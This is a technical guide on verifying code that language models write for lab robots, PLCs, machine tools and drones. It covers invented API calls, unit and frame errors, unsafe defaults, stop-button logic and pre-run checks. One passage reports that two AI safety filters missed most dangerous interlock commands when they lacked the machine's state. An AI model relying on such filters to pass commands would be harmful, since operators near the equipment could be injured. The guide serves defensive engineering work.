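The plate heats to 80 °C and the robot adds the reagent. Python then fails to find `hold` and stops with an error before it reaches the last line, so the heater stays on. If this happens in the evening, the sample may dry out overnight, and whoever arrives first the next morning may touch a hot plate.

According to the *Temperature Module* page of Opentrons' documentation, the module holds its temperature until the program sets a new one or calls `deactivate()`, and the robot doesn't switch it off automatically when a program ends. One of the company's examples for the heater-shaker calls `deactivate_heater()` in an ordinary last line, which won't run if an error stops the program earlier. A model that imitates the example will reproduce this weakness.

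Willison suggests correcting the invented call and running the program again. Here, the second run wrongly adds another 50 microlitres of reagent to the same well, this time without an error message.

Willison's ranking still holds in one respect, because the operator can at least see from a crash that something went wrong. But whether an invented call is harmless depends on when the error appears. In the ABC-Bench test, the errors appeared while a person was loading the program, before the robot had moved anything.

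### Resolve every call first, and put shutdown in a cleanup block

To resolve a call is to look up its name in the installed API and confirm that the function exists. A program can do this in its first few lines, before it heats or moves anything:

```
needed = [(heater, "set_temperature"), (pipette, "transfer"),
          (heater, "hold"), (heater, "deactivate")]
for device, name in needed:
    if not hasattr(device, name):
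        raise SystemExit(f"No function {name}. Nothing has moved.")
```

This version stops at `hold` while the plate is still cold. The list has to include the shutdown calls, because an invented `heater.turn_off()` would otherwise fail when the operator needs it. Some drivers accept any name and pass it on to the device, so this check can't catch invented names. For those drivers, the names have to come from the device's own list of commands.

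Resolving the calls doesn't prevent crashes from other causes, such as a blocked pipette or a lost connection. The shutdown therefore belongs in a cleanup block, which Python marks with `finally`:

```
try:
    heater.set_temperature(celsius=80)
    pipette.transfer(50, reservoir["A1"], plate["B1"])
    time.sleep(600)                                  # ten minutes
finally:
    heater.deactivate()
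```

Python runs the `finally` block whether the code in the `try` block succeeds, fails or is interrupted by the operator pressing Ctrl+C. The call that starts the heater is inside `try` because it could fail after the heater is on, while waiting for the plate to warm up. The `finally` block should contain only actions that are safe wherever the program stops. Switching off this heater is safe, but opening a gripper isn't, since it may be holding a vial in the air.

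Python can't run a cleanup block if the operating system kills the process outright or the computer loses power. On Linux, an ordinary request to terminate also skips the block unless the program handles that signal. This can happen with no one at the bench, for example when a coding tool kills a command that exceeds its time limit, and the heater's own controller then keeps the plate at 80 °C.

Protection against this has to be outside the program. For example, a watchdog timer in the heater can cut the power if messages from the computer stop arriving. The program then has to keep sending messages during the ten-minute wait, so it can't sleep the whole time.

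### What each check catches

Supplying documentation makes errors less likely, while the other three checks reject a program or request that contains them.

| Check | Invented function | Wrong parameters | Real function, wrong effect | Wrong version or dialect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current documentation in the prompt | Reduces | Reduces | May reduce | Reduces |
| Type checker | Catches | Catches wrong number or type | Misses | Catches if it reads the installed version |
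| Vendor's compiler | Catches | Catches wrong number or type | Misses | Catches calls the dialect lacks |
| Schema for requests | Rejects | Rejects values outside the stated limits | Misses | Rejects if the schema matches the device |

**Documentation** is the easiest safeguard to add. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested older models, including GPT-4o mini, on 270 changes to Python libraries made after the models were trained. When the models were given only a short description of the change, 43% of the programs that tried to use the new API ran. When they were also given the full documentation, 66% ran. The models did worst with existing functions whose name, parameters or return type had changed. Telling a model to check its code against the documentation helped further, but wrong parameters still accounted for about a quarter of the remaining programs that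 failed to run.

Newer models should follow documentation better, but the documentation has to match the installed version. Willison also recommends adding a few dozen lines of working example code, because models are good at imitating examples. For a laboratory, the best examples are programs that have already run on the same machine.

**A type checker** reads a program without running it and compares each call with the library's declared functions and parameter types. It can catch errors that a simulated run misses. Suppose a program starts by checking whether the plate is still hot from an earlier job:

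```
if hs_mod.current_temperature > 40:
    hs_mod.wait_until_cool()         # no such function
```

Opentrons' simulator always returns 23 °C when no target temperature is set. The simulated run therefore skips the second line and finishes without an error, but the real program crashes the first time the plate is hot. A type checker checks both lines, but it accepts the swapped wells in the earlier `transfer` call because both are wells. It also generally accepts any text as a labware name, so it would have missed one of the most common errors in the ABC-Bench test.

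The vendor's compiler can provide a similar check for PLC programs. Kersting and colleagues connected models to Mitsubishi Electric's compiler and returned its errors to the models for repair. They tested each configuration on the same 100 requests. GPT-5's programs compiled 87% of the time with retrieved documentation and 56% without it. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 73% and 38%.

A small model trained on Mitsubishi code reached 86% with documentation, but it often wrote incoherent logic and used functions incorrectly, and users preferred GPT-4.1's code. A program that compiles may still behave incorrectly. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026), 84% of generated programs compiled but only 72% passed when run.

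The result of the check depends on which compiler does it. Siemens' dialect has its own blocks for copying data, such as `MOVE_BLK`, which the verification tool in *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) does not yet support. A general tool may therefore reject a valid Siemens program, or accept standard code that the controller can't run.

**A schema** is a formal description of the requests that a system accepts, including their fields, types and limits. A simple one, written with the Python library Pydantic, might be:

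```
class Dispense(BaseModel):
    reagent: Literal["buffer", "glucose", "ribose"]
    volume_ul: float = Field(ge=1, le=50)
```

The model fills in fields instead of writing device calls, and code that people have already tested turns those fields into commands. A request for an unlisted reagent fails, as does one for 500 microlitres.

OpenAI used this approach when it connected GPT-5 to the automated laboratory of Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, to find cheaper mixtures for making proteins outside living cells. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) explains that strict validation before each experiment kept out "paper experiments", which look plausible in text but which a robot can't carry out. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the full study by Smith, Wong and colleagues, reports that GPT-5 designed 384-well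 plates and that the schema checked the layout, controls, number of repeats, available reagents and permitted volumes. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the programs that ran the instruments. Because some designs failed the checks, the team generated twice as many as it needed.

This limits flexibility, since the model can request only what the staff have provided for. *Self-Building Labs* (2026) describes a less restrictive arrangement, in which GPT-6 Astra wrote workflows and called the equipment's tools itself. Each instrument came with a machine-readable schema and documentation of its functions and valid input ranges. Keeping that description with the instrument makes it easier to update both together, but someone still has to make the updates.

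Smith and colleagues found fundamental design flaws in only two of the 480 plates that the laboratory ran over the six rounds. In one, GPT-5 had changed a fixed buffer volume to make room for other ingredients, which took the wells over their 20-microlitre total. The team added a rule to the schema to prevent this. The other flaw came from GPT-5's own code for converting nanolitres to microlitres, which divided by a million instead of a thousand. Every well on that plate contained only glucose and ribose, and none made protein.

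## Checking units, coordinates and amounts

Python stores the 25 in `speed=25` without a unit. The unit is only in the manual or in the mind of whoever wrote the line. If a language model assumes the wrong unit, a volume can be a thousand times too small, but the call still has a real name and the right type of parameter, so the checks in the previous section accept it. The device then carries out the wrong command as written, usually without reporting an error.

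### The same number in two units

| Line in the program | Intended meaning | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| `G1 X25` | Move to 25 mm | Moves to 25 inches, or 635 mm |
| `joint.move_to(90)` | Turn to 90 degrees | Tries to turn to 90 radians, about 14 full turns |
| `arm.move_by(z=0.05)` | Rise 0.05 metres | Rises 0.05 mm |
| `pump.dispense(0.5)` | Dispense 0.5 millilitres | Dispenses 0.5 microlitres |
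| `delay(600)` | Wait 600 seconds | Waits 600 milliseconds |
| `IF Level > 90` | Act when the tank is 90% full | Acts at 90 raw counts, or 0.3% full |

Most computer-controlled machine tools run on G-code, in which the command `G20` selects inches and `G21` selects millimetres. The setting lasts until another command changes it. A generated program that contains neither command runs in the machine's default unit or in the unit the previous job set. If that unit is inches, a move meant to be 25 mm becomes 635 mm.

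A full turn is 2π radians, so 90 radians is about 14.3 turns. Few robot joints can turn that far, and the controller will normally reject the command. The third line is more dangerous because its number is far too small. If the gripper is holding a rack and rises only 0.05 mm, the next command drags the rack sideways across the bench.

Raw counts are the integers that an input module produces from a sensor's signal. Siemens' S7 controllers normally represent a sensor's full range as 0 to 27,648. Consider a program that should close a tank's inlet valve when the tank is 90 percent full. If the program mistakes counts for percentages, it closes the valve almost at once, and the operator sees an empty tank. If a model instead copies the threshold from a controller whose scale ends at 32,767, the valve is set to close at 29,490 counts. That is above the normal maximum on the Siemens controller,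 so the valve stays open after the level passes the top of the sensor's range.

### Flipped axes and wrong frames

Coordinates also depend on a *reference frame*, which is an origin and the directions of the axes. A camera may locate a vial 0.10 metres to the right of the centre of its image. If the program passes 0.10 to `move_to` without converting it, the gripper goes to a point 0.10 metres from the arm's base.

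Drone programs can give directions in a *body frame*, which turns with the drone, or a *world frame*, which does not. Suppose a drone faces north and has to turn 90 degrees clockwise, then fly four metres to its left. After the turn it faces east, so its left is north. A program that works out "left" from the original heading sends it four metres west, and it ends up 5.7 metres from where it should be. In the AirSim simulator, the vertical coordinate z increases downwards, as is common in aviation, so a program that adds five to z to make the drone climb sends it towards the ground.

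In *GSCE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o on 44 tasks, including the turn-and-fly-left instruction. They wrote the direction rules into the prompt because models have limited prior knowledge of them, and added three worked examples that applied the rules. This raised success rates significantly compared with a prompt that contained only general guidelines and a list of functions.

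A machine tool usually measures positions from an origin on the workpiece, which the operator sets for each job. If that origin is out of date, a correct program can still cut in the wrong place. *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* (2026) notes that a new clamp or a different size of stock can cause a collision even if the toolpath was sound. The paper therefore calls for an independent check after the model has written the code.

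### How often models make these errors

No published study appears to measure how often model-written code for robots, drones or machine tools contains unit or frame errors. The nearest count comes from *AeroEval* (Astu, Rabha and Simmhan, 2026), in which OpenAI's o3-mini wrote programs for simulated drone missions. One set of runs checked only syntax, function calls and whether the code seemed to match the request. In those runs, all ten farm surveys started from the positive y edge of the field, although the request required the positive x edge. All ten radio-tower inspections broke the rules on altitude or on the spacing between passes.

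The model failed in all ten attempts, which shows that a model can repeat a frame error reliably. This doesn't establish a general error rate, because all ten attempts used essentially the same request, and the model may have misread the wording instead of confusing the axes.

Evidence from other kinds of software suggests that unit errors are common. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had to program a plan for an asteroid-mining mission. The researchers reviewed more than 600 debugging iterations by hand and found that inconsistent units and coordinates were the most critical and pervasive source of error. The model mixed kilometres with metres and days with seconds, and often combined the problem's units with a library's different default units.

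*Enhancing Reasoning to Adapt Large Language Models for Domain-Specific Applications* (2025) tested this last mistake by having models draw shapes in millimetres with a chip-layout library that uses micrometres by default. All of them struggled. Some ignored the requested unit, and others guessed the default wrongly. Llama models tended to assume it was millimetres, Claude models sometimes assumed nanometres, and GPT-4o occasionally assumed metres. These models are now old, and neither study involved a moving machine.

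There is no count partly because studies of robot programs often classify failures by their symptoms. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) sorts failures by where they become observable, which may be several steps after the decision that caused them. It classified 36% of the failed objects from an error message and 47% from the part of the goal that remained unmet. A wrong unit could have caused either kind of failure. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) comes closer to causes by treating geometric coding as one of four abilities that robot agents need. Across thirteen models, those with lower error rates in these abilities tended to perform better. However, geometric coding covers much more than units or frames.

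### AutoLabs: calculating amounts for a chemistry robot

Amounts are easier to score than movements because a chemist can work out the correct contents of every vial in advance. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) did this for AutoLabs, a system that turns a description of an experiment into instructions for a liquid handler called Big Kahuna. Without AutoLabs, a scientist and an engineer can need weeks to prepare an experiment for this robot, according to PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026).

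*AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2026) describes a supervising model that passes work to five specialised agents. The agents clarify the request, calculate amounts, assign chemicals to vials, add operations such as heating and stirring, and put the steps in order. The models write the procedure in a fixed format, and mostly conventional code converts it into a file for the robot.

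The researchers wrote reference procedures for five experiments:

| Experiment | Task | Steps in the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prepare eight calibration samples of naphthalene in methanol | 6 |
| 2 | Prepare electrolytes from three salts and a diluted additive | 11 |
| 3 | React benzaldehyde with eight compounds at three ammonia concentrations | 17 |
| 4 | Combine acids and alcohols, then dilute samples into a second plate | 21 |
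| 5 | Run similar reactions for six different lengths of time | 15 |

To measure errors in amounts, they added up how much of each chemical each vial would receive and compared it with the reference. The measure is the *normalised root mean square error* (nRMSE):

```
nRMSE = sqrt( sum of (generated - reference)² / N )
        / (largest reference amount - smallest reference amount)
```

N is the number of chemical and vial pairs, and zero is a perfect score. Suppose three vials should receive 100, 200 and 300 microlitres, but the last gets 360. The squared errors are 0, 0 and 3,600, the square root of their average is 34.6, and dividing by the range of 200 gives 0.17. The score can be close to zero despite a serious mistake. If 99 of 100 amounts are perfect and the last is wrong by 30% of the range, the score is only 0.03.

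A separate score, F1, measures whether the procedure has the right steps. It falls when steps are missing or extra, and its maximum is 1.

The team ran each of 20 configurations ten times. No person helped, and every question from the model got an automatic reply to use its best judgement. The largest improvement came from replacing GPT-4o with o3-mini, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering. On the four harder experiments, this reduced the error in amounts by 75% when one agent did all the work and by 83% when several shared it. The best configuration combined several o3-mini agents with calculation tools and a checklist, and its average nRMSE was about 0.03.

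In Experiment 2, the weaker model, GPT-4o, treated a 1% additive solution as if it were pure. Each vial needs a final volume of 500 microlitres. For a final concentration of 0.4%, that requires 2 microlitres of pure additive, or 200 microlitres of the solution. With GPT-4o's error, the robot would add only 2 microlitres of the solution, giving the vial a hundredth of the intended additive. The correct and incorrect volumes are both in microlitres, so there is no unit to correct.

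AutoLabs also has two ways to correct its own work. In *guided* checks, a model goes through a checklist that requires, among other things, solids in milligrams and liquids in microlitres. In *unguided* checks, o3-mini reviews the whole procedure for any mistake, up to five times. Guided checks improved the choice of steps. Unguided checks reduced the error in amounts by 37% for a single GPT-4o agent and by more than half for the other groups, although o3-mini's stronger reasoning probably explains much of the gain. Unguided checks also introduced unnecessary steps, such as adding the water in several portions.

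Neither kind of check eliminated the recurring errors, which were wrong units, miscalculated dilutions, missing operations such as stirring, and unnecessary additions of solvent. The calculation tools also introduced an error in Experiment 3, when an agent entered "ammonia" instead of "28% ammonia" and the tool returned the wrong concentration. PNNL's announcement says that AutoLabs successfully translated the descriptions in every instance, which is more favourable than the paper's error analysis.

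The researchers then had people answer the system's questions. With three data scientists and software engineers who knew little chemistry, results on the simple and moderately difficult experiments were worse than when the model used its own judgement. A systems engineer who knew the robot improved most results considerably. In Experiment 3, AutoLabs initially left density out of its calculations but noted this in its output, and the engineer had it recalculate. The correction matters for a dense liquid such as benzyl bromide. The required 0.75 millimoles weigh 128 milligrams and take up 89 microlitres, but a program that assumed the density of water would dispense 128 microlitres, or 44% too much.

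The engineer still missed some errors, including omitted stirring commands and caps assigned to the wrong plate. One expert isn't enough to show how experts perform in general, but this result supports combining expert review with automatic checks.

Panapitiya and colleagues require a person to verify each procedure before the robot runs it, because AutoLabs receives the robot's constraints as written instructions, which a model may not follow. Panapitiya told Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Inside AutoLabs*, that models tend to lose track of their instructions as a conversation grows longer. All five procedures made with the engineer passed in the robot's simulation mode, and the team ran the first two on the real robot. Newer models should calculate better than GPT-4o and o3-mini, but they still need to be told whether a bottle holds a pure chemical or a 1% solution.

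### Range checks and thousandfold errors

A range check compares a number with a minimum and a maximum. If a unit error multiplies a value by a factor *k*, the result stays within the maximum whenever the correct value is no more than the maximum divided by *k*. Larger errors are therefore more likely to be caught, but even a thousandfold error can pass if the correct value is small enough.

| Error | Factor | Upper limit | Passes if the correct value is at most |
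|---|---|---|---|
| Millimetres read as metres | 1,000 | Arm reaches 700 mm | 0.7 mm |
| Microlitres read as millilitres | 1,000 | Vial holds 20 ml | 20 microlitres |
| Degrees read as radians | 57.3 | Joint turns 180 degrees | 3.1 degrees |
| Millimetres read as inches | 25.4 | Tool travels 400 mm | 15.7 mm |
| Density of benzyl bromide ignored | 1.44 | Vial holds 1.2 ml | 0.83 ml |

The reach limit catches almost every case in the first row, because an arm rarely needs a target within 0.7 mm of its base. The density error goes uncaught for most volumes the vial can hold.

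The second row is a counterexample to the rule. In *AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2025 preprint), the robot's instructions allow vials from 1.2 to 20 millilitres. Chemists often add 10 microlitres of a catalyst, and if the code uses 10 millilitres by mistake, that volume still fits easily in the largest vial. The pipette's capacity may not expose the mistake either, because Opentrons' `transfer` function splits a volume that is too large for the pipette into several trips. A small pipette can therefore deliver a large wrong volume without any error message.

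Many thousandfold errors also make an amount too small, and an upper limit can't catch these. GPT-5's conversion error at Ginkgo was of this kind, and it reached the plate despite the schema. A minimum above zero would catch most of them. If the permitted range is 1 to 50 microlitres and the correct value lies within it, a thousandfold error in either direction will always fall outside the range. A tenfold error can still pass, for example by changing 5 microlitres to 50.

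Even when an error is large enough to cause a failure, the model may fix the wrong thing. In the asteroid study, programs sometimes passed distances in astronomical units to a solver that needed kilometres, an error by a factor of about 150 million. The solver found no trajectory, and the model often responded by widening the launch window. A range check's error message should therefore give the value, its unit and the permitted range, as in "x is 400 metres; the arm reaches 0.70 metres".

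Limits set for a particular job catch more errors than limits set for the machine. The arm may be capable of 1 metre per second, but a limit of 0.10 metres per second for handling a rack of open tubes would catch a mistaken 0.5. A later section explains how to enforce these limits outside the generated program.

### Quantities that carry units

A safer program stores each number together with its unit. Python's Pint library does this:

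```
import pint
u = pint.UnitRegistry()

def move_to(x, y, z):
    arm.move_to(x=x.m_as("metre"), y=y.m_as("metre"), z=z.m_as("metre"))

move_to(400 * u.mm, 100 * u.mm, 250 * u.mm)
```

The method `m_as` converts each length to metres just before the call to the arm. If the model writes `move_to(400, 100, 250)`, Python stops with an error because a plain number has no `m_as`, and the arm does not move. The conversion appears in only one place, so a person can check it once against the manual. For this to work, generated code must go through `move_to` and have no direct access to the arm.

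Structured Text already does something similar for time. A programmer writes ten minutes as `T#10m` and 600 milliseconds as `T#600ms`, which makes the unit explicit.

Libraries such as Pint also perform *dimensional analysis*, which checks whether a formula combines compatible kinds of quantity. To do this by hand:

1. Write down the dimension of each quantity, such as length (L), time (T) or mass (M). Speed is L/T.
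2. Multiply and divide the dimensions as the formula does. Distance divided by speed is L ÷ (L/T), which gives T.
3. Check that both sides of every sum, comparison and assignment have the same dimension.

If a program calculates a waiting time as distance multiplied by speed, the result has the dimension L²/T instead of T, so the formula is wrong whatever the numbers are.

Metres and millimetres both have the dimension of length, so dimensional analysis alone accepts one in place of the other. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 through this kind of error. Ground software reported the effect of the spacecraft's thrusters in pound-force seconds, but the navigation software treated the numbers as newton-seconds. Both units measure impulse, but one pound-force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.45. The small errors accumulated over the journey,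 and the spacecraft came within about 57 kilometres of the surface of Mars instead of the planned 226. Comparing units as well as dimensions would have exposed the mismatch, but the file passed between the two programs contained numbers without units.

Researchers later built checkers for robot code written by people. Phriky Units, released in 2017, checks programs for the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used collection of robot software. It starts from the known units of ROS's standard messages and tracks them through the program's arithmetic, so programmers don't have to label every variable. PhysFrame, from 2021, checks reference frames in a similar way. Both tools depend on conventions that a private laboratory API may not follow.

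Several errors remain even when every unit is correct:

- **Angles.** Radians count as dimensionless, so Pint accepts a dimensionless quantity of 90 as 90 radians.
- **Wrong labels.** If the model writes `0.4 * u.mm` for a distance of 0.4 metres, Pint faithfully converts the wrong value.
- **Different origins.** Heights above the bench and heights above the arm's base are both lengths.
- **Different substances.** A microlitre of pure additive and a microlitre of 1% solution are both volumes.
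- **Unsafe values.** The robot dog's metre per second for five seconds is a correct way to describe five metres.

*Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) describes a coordinate-origin error in PX4, a human-written autopilot. If the recorded home altitude changes during a flight, PX4 uses the new value to check whether the drone has reached its target but keeps flying towards the old target. Checking dimensions would not catch this error, because both altitudes are lengths. GPT-5.4 found it in all three trials when given only the relevant code. No model found it in the complete files, so anyone using a model to review code should give it one calculation at a time.

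### Recomputing the result by a second route

Reading a calculation again often repeats the mistake in it. A better check starts from the result that the user asked for and works out the same quantity in a different way. For the electrolyte in Experiment 2, the faulty plan adds 2 microlitres of the 1% solution and 498 of solvent:

```
solution, solvent = 2, 498                # microlitres
total = solution + solvent
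assert total == 500                       # passes
additive = solution * 0.01 / total        # 0.00004, or 0.004%
assert abs(additive - 0.004) < 0.0002     # the request was 0.4%: fails
```

The total volume is correct, so the plan would pass a check of the total alone. Calculating the additive's final concentration exposes the hundredfold error, and the program stops before the robot moves. The 0.01 has to come from the label on the bottle, because if the check takes it from the model's own table of chemicals, both calculations can contain the same mistake.

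Another useful check is to add up how much the program will draw from each bottle. If the plan needs 40 millilitres of a reagent and the laboratory normally uses 4 for such a plate, someone should find out why. With GPT-5's conversion error, the total for most reagents would have been close to zero.

The second way to check movement is to calculate positions from the trace and compare them with measurements in a coordinate frame that a person can check. Astu and colleagues added a model that reviewed the drone's recorded path in simulation, and allowed up to 15 attempts per run. With these changes, eight of ten farm surveys succeeded, compared with one of ten when the first program had to be right. But in a separate test, the reviewing model accepted three of the twelve paths that an expert had rejected. It read the coordinates and a written description of the field but had no geometric tools.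 Ordinary code can check more reliably that the survey starts at the correct edge, by comparing the survey's first x coordinate with the measured position of that edge.

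## Checking starting states, defaults, timing and response to faults

An *unsafe default* is a dangerous value or behaviour that a program takes on because nobody specified a different one. It can cause the machine to do harm even when every number in the program is correct. For example, the tank overflowed because no line of code closed its valve. Unsafe defaults are easy to miss in review because they appear nowhere in the code, and reviewers naturally check the lines that are there.

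### Starting states and inherited settings

Every variable in a PLC program already has a value at the first scan. A Boolean starts as `FALSE` unless the program gives it another starting value, and a variable marked `RETAIN` keeps the value it had before the power went off:

```
VAR
    CoolingValve : BOOL;     // FALSE after power-up, so the valve is closed
END_VAR
VAR RETAIN
    Step : INT;              // keeps its value through a power cut
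END_VAR
```

If the power fails while a reactor is hot, the PLC restarts with the cooling valve closed, and the valve stays closed until a line of code opens it. Because `Step` is retained, the program also resumes at the step it had reached, even if an operator has opened or emptied the vessel in the meantime.

*Secure PLC Coding Practices* (2021) lists twenty recommendations for PLC programmers, one of which is to define a safe state for restarts, with each output switched on, switched off or kept in its previous state. According to the guidance reprinted in Inst Tools' *#15 PLC Best Practices* (2021), a controller that can't restart safely should raise an alert and issue no new commands.

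Switching an output off is sometimes unsafe. *Hardware and Software Logic* (Lundteigen, 2026), a university course text, gives the example of a crane with an emergency button that disconnects the load. Dropping the load may be safe if the area below is empty, but not if people are standing there. Only someone who knows the plant can choose the safe state for each output, so the request should state it. Rockwell Automation's *Specification of Safety Function* has a useful format for this, which lists the signal each sensor gives in standard operation and how each actuator should react when it is switched off or loses power.

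Settings can also carry over within a single program. In G-code, a feed rate stays in force until another line changes it:

```
G1 X80 F2000      ; large cutter in soft foam, 2000 mm per minute
T2 M6             ; change to a thin cutter for the aluminium part
G1 X25            ; no new F, so still 2000 mm per minute
```

The thin cutter will probably break. If the code also doesn't select the new tool's length offset, the machine keeps using the old one, and a longer tool cuts too deep. A reviewer can search for every tool change and check that a speed, a feed rate and a length offset follow it.

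### Waiting too long or not long enough

A program that waits for a sensor needs a limit on the wait. If the tank's level switch sticks, `TankFull` never becomes `TRUE`, and even a program that closes the valve on that signal will flood the floor. A timer can limit the damage:

```
FillTimer(IN := InletValve, PT := T#90s);   // a normal fill takes 60 seconds
IF FillTimer.Q THEN
    InletValve := FALSE;
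    FillAlarm := TRUE;
END_IF;
```

`FillTimer.Q` becomes `TRUE` when the valve has been open for 90 seconds. The line that opens the valve should also require `NOT FillAlarm`. Otherwise, the next press of the start button opens the valve for another 90 seconds.

*Secure PLC Coding Practices* recommends basing an operation's time limits on how long it should physically take, and having the PLC check any timer value that comes from outside the program. If someone changes an alarm delay from 1.3 seconds to five minutes, the alarm may never sound.

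The same problem arises when the connection fails while a machine is waiting for its next command. A robot told to drive forward may keep driving. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires remote-controlled mobile machinery to stop automatically if no validation signal arrives within a specified time.

The opposite mistake is to use a fixed wait in place of a sensor check:

```
GripTimer(IN := GripperClose, PT := T#1s);
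LiftUp := GripTimer.Q;                      // after one second, gripped or not
```

This works as long as the gripper closes within a second. When the air pressure is low and closing takes 1.4 seconds, the lift rises without the part, as in the opening example of *PLCWorld*. The commands still appear in the right order in the trace, so a reviewer who checks only the order will approve the program. The lift should depend on a sensor that confirms the grip, with a timeout in case the confirmation never comes:

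```
LiftUp := GripperClose AND GripConfirmed;
```

A fixed wait is correct when the process itself needs a certain amount of time, such as keeping a sample warm for ten minutes. For every `sleep` or timer, a reviewer can ask what should have happened by the time it ends and whether a sensor could confirm it.

### Restarts, failed sensors and conflicting commands

Suppose a worker opens a guard to clear a jam on a conveyor controlled by this line:

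```
Conveyor := RunSelected AND GuardClosed;
```

The conveyor stops when the guard opens. But `RunSelected` is still `TRUE`, so the conveyor starts again the moment the guard closes, perhaps while a colleague is reaching in from the other side. A safer version requires someone to press the start button again:

```
Conveyor := (StartButton OR Conveyor) AND GuardClosed;
```

The `Conveyor` on the right is the value from the previous scan, which keeps the conveyor running after the operator releases the button. Opening the guard sets `Conveyor` to `FALSE`, and closing the guard doesn't change it back. This version still restarts by itself if the start button is stuck down.

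Rockwell Automation's *Emergency Stop (ESTOP)*, the documentation page for a ready-made PLC instruction, describes a choice the programmer has to make between manual and automatic reset. With manual reset, the output stays off until the reset input changes from 0 to 1, so a stuck reset button can't restart the machine. With automatic reset, the output comes back on once both stop inputs have returned to their running state for 50 milliseconds, and the page notes that safety standards then require other measures to prevent an unexpected start. The instruction isn't available in Structured Text, so a model writing in that language may write its own reset logic instead.

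Failed sensors cause trouble when the program treats their readings as real:

```
Heater := Temperature < 80.0;
```

If the sensor's wire breaks and the input reads zero, the heater stays on however hot the plant gets. Many input modules report a broken wire or an impossible signal, and the program can use that report:

```
Heater := SensorOK AND (Temperature < 80.0);
```

Some pairs of outputs must never be on together, such as the forward and reverse commands of a motor. Each command therefore has to block the other:

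```
MotorForward := ForwardRequest AND NOT ReverseRequest;
MotorReverse := ReverseRequest AND NOT ForwardRequest;
```

A program that never turns on a motor's forward and reverse outputs together can still short-circuit the supply. According to Lundteigen, a contactor, the heavy switch that connects a motor to its supply, typically takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to respond. A PLC with a 10-millisecond scan can therefore switch on the reverse contactor before the forward one has opened. *Secure PLC Coding Practices* suggests a delay between the two commands when fast switching could damage the equipment, and an alarm if both signals are ever on.

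The command "Start the motor in reverse" is harmless when the motor is standing still but dangerous when it is running forward. A filter that receives only the text can't distinguish these cases. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (2026), a study of plain-language commands for industrial controllers, tested two general-purpose safety filters without giving them the plant's rules or the machine's state. Llama-Guard 3 flagged none of the 28 commands in the interlock group. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of them, but it also flagged 26 of 49 harmless commands, so its flags are little help to an operator. Neither filter had the information it needed, so the results show less about the filters' quality than about where to put such a check, which has to be somewhere it can read the machine's state.

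### The stop button

A stop button can stop working without any sign of a fault, depending on how it is wired and how the code interprets its signal. A *normally open* button passes no current until someone presses it, while a *normally closed* button passes current until then. The PLC's input reads 1 when current flows and 0 when it doesn't, so it reads 0 if the wire is cut, whichever type of button is used.

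The program can treat either value as the command to stop:

```
Motor := (StartButton OR Motor) AND NOT StopButton;   // A: stops on 1
Motor := (StartButton OR Motor) AND StopButton;       // B: stops on 0
```

| Button and wire | Input, released | Input, pressed | With code A | With code B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally open, intact | 0 | 1 | Works correctly | Motor runs only while someone holds the stop button |
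| Normally open, cut | 0 | 0 | Motor runs and the stop button does nothing | Motor can't run |
| Normally closed, intact | 1 | 0 | Motor runs only while someone holds the stop button | Works correctly |
| Normally closed, cut | 0 | 0 | Motor can run and the stop button does nothing | Motor stops at once |

If the wire to the normally open button breaks, Code A loses its stop function, and the operator finds out only when pressing the button does nothing. Code A passes every test while the wire is intact. Code B with a normally closed button is fail-safe, because a cut wire has the same effect as pressing the button.

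The two mismatched pairs are easy to notice because the motor won't start normally. If the button is normally closed and the program uses code A, changing the program to code B gives the fail-safe pair. Replacing the button with a normally open one also gets the motor running, but it creates the silent fault. A model given only the report that the motor won't start might suggest either fix.

One reason to expect code A from a language model is that it reads like English, with the motor running when the stop button is not pressed. Code B looks like a mistake, though it would read just as naturally if the input were called `StopReleased`. Another reason is that public examples contain the error. PLC Academy's *Why You Should Use Normally Closed For Stop Buttons* admits that its author published a start-stop circuit with this fault. In Control Design's *Why your e-stop button logic can be a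 liability*, the automation columnist Jeremy Pollard complains that inexperienced programmers regularly get stop buttons wrong in this way.

Writing "normally closed" in the request may be ambiguous, because people use the term inconsistently. Lundteigen notes that "normal" means the resting position when it describes a contact, but the state during ordinary operation when it describes a control signal. Rockwell Automation labels the two inputs of its emergency-stop instruction "Normally Open", even though a value of 0 stops the machine. Giving the values themselves is clearer: "The stop input reads 1 when released, 0 when pressed and 0 if the wire is cut." Someone can then confirm them by disconnecting the wire and watching the input.

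Pollard describes one way that even the fail-safe pair can fail. The contact block, which holds the button's electrical contacts, can fall off the back. In a normally closed button, the contacts may then stay closed, so the input still reads 1 and pressing the button does nothing. This is one reason machines also need an emergency-stop circuit that cuts the power.

### AEGIS and the reused pipette tip

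In a laboratory, an unsafe default may damage nothing except the result. This Opentrons program copies two DNA samples and a water control into a plate for PCR:

```
sources = [dna["A1"], dna["A2"], water["A1"]]      # the last is the control
pipette.transfer(5, sources, plate.rows()[0][:3])
```

The program doesn't set `new_tip`, so Opentrons' `transfer` command uses the default, `"once"`, and keeps one tip for the whole command. The tip that touched both DNA samples therefore goes into the control, which may then wrongly test positive. Syntax checks and the simulator accept the program because it is valid. Adding `new_tip="always"` prevents this contamination.

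The pre-run check in *AEGIS* looks for this kind of error. A language model receives the program, the 22 written rules and a short reference on how Opentrons' commands behave, including `new_tip`. In a single reply, it names the type of test, goes through the rules, lists the wells affected and passes or fails the program. Besides contamination, the rules cover the order of steps, missing steps, and liquids taken from or sent to the wrong place. One rule about protein measurements, for example, requires the robot to dispense the standards from lowest to highest concentration, so that residue in the tip has less effect.

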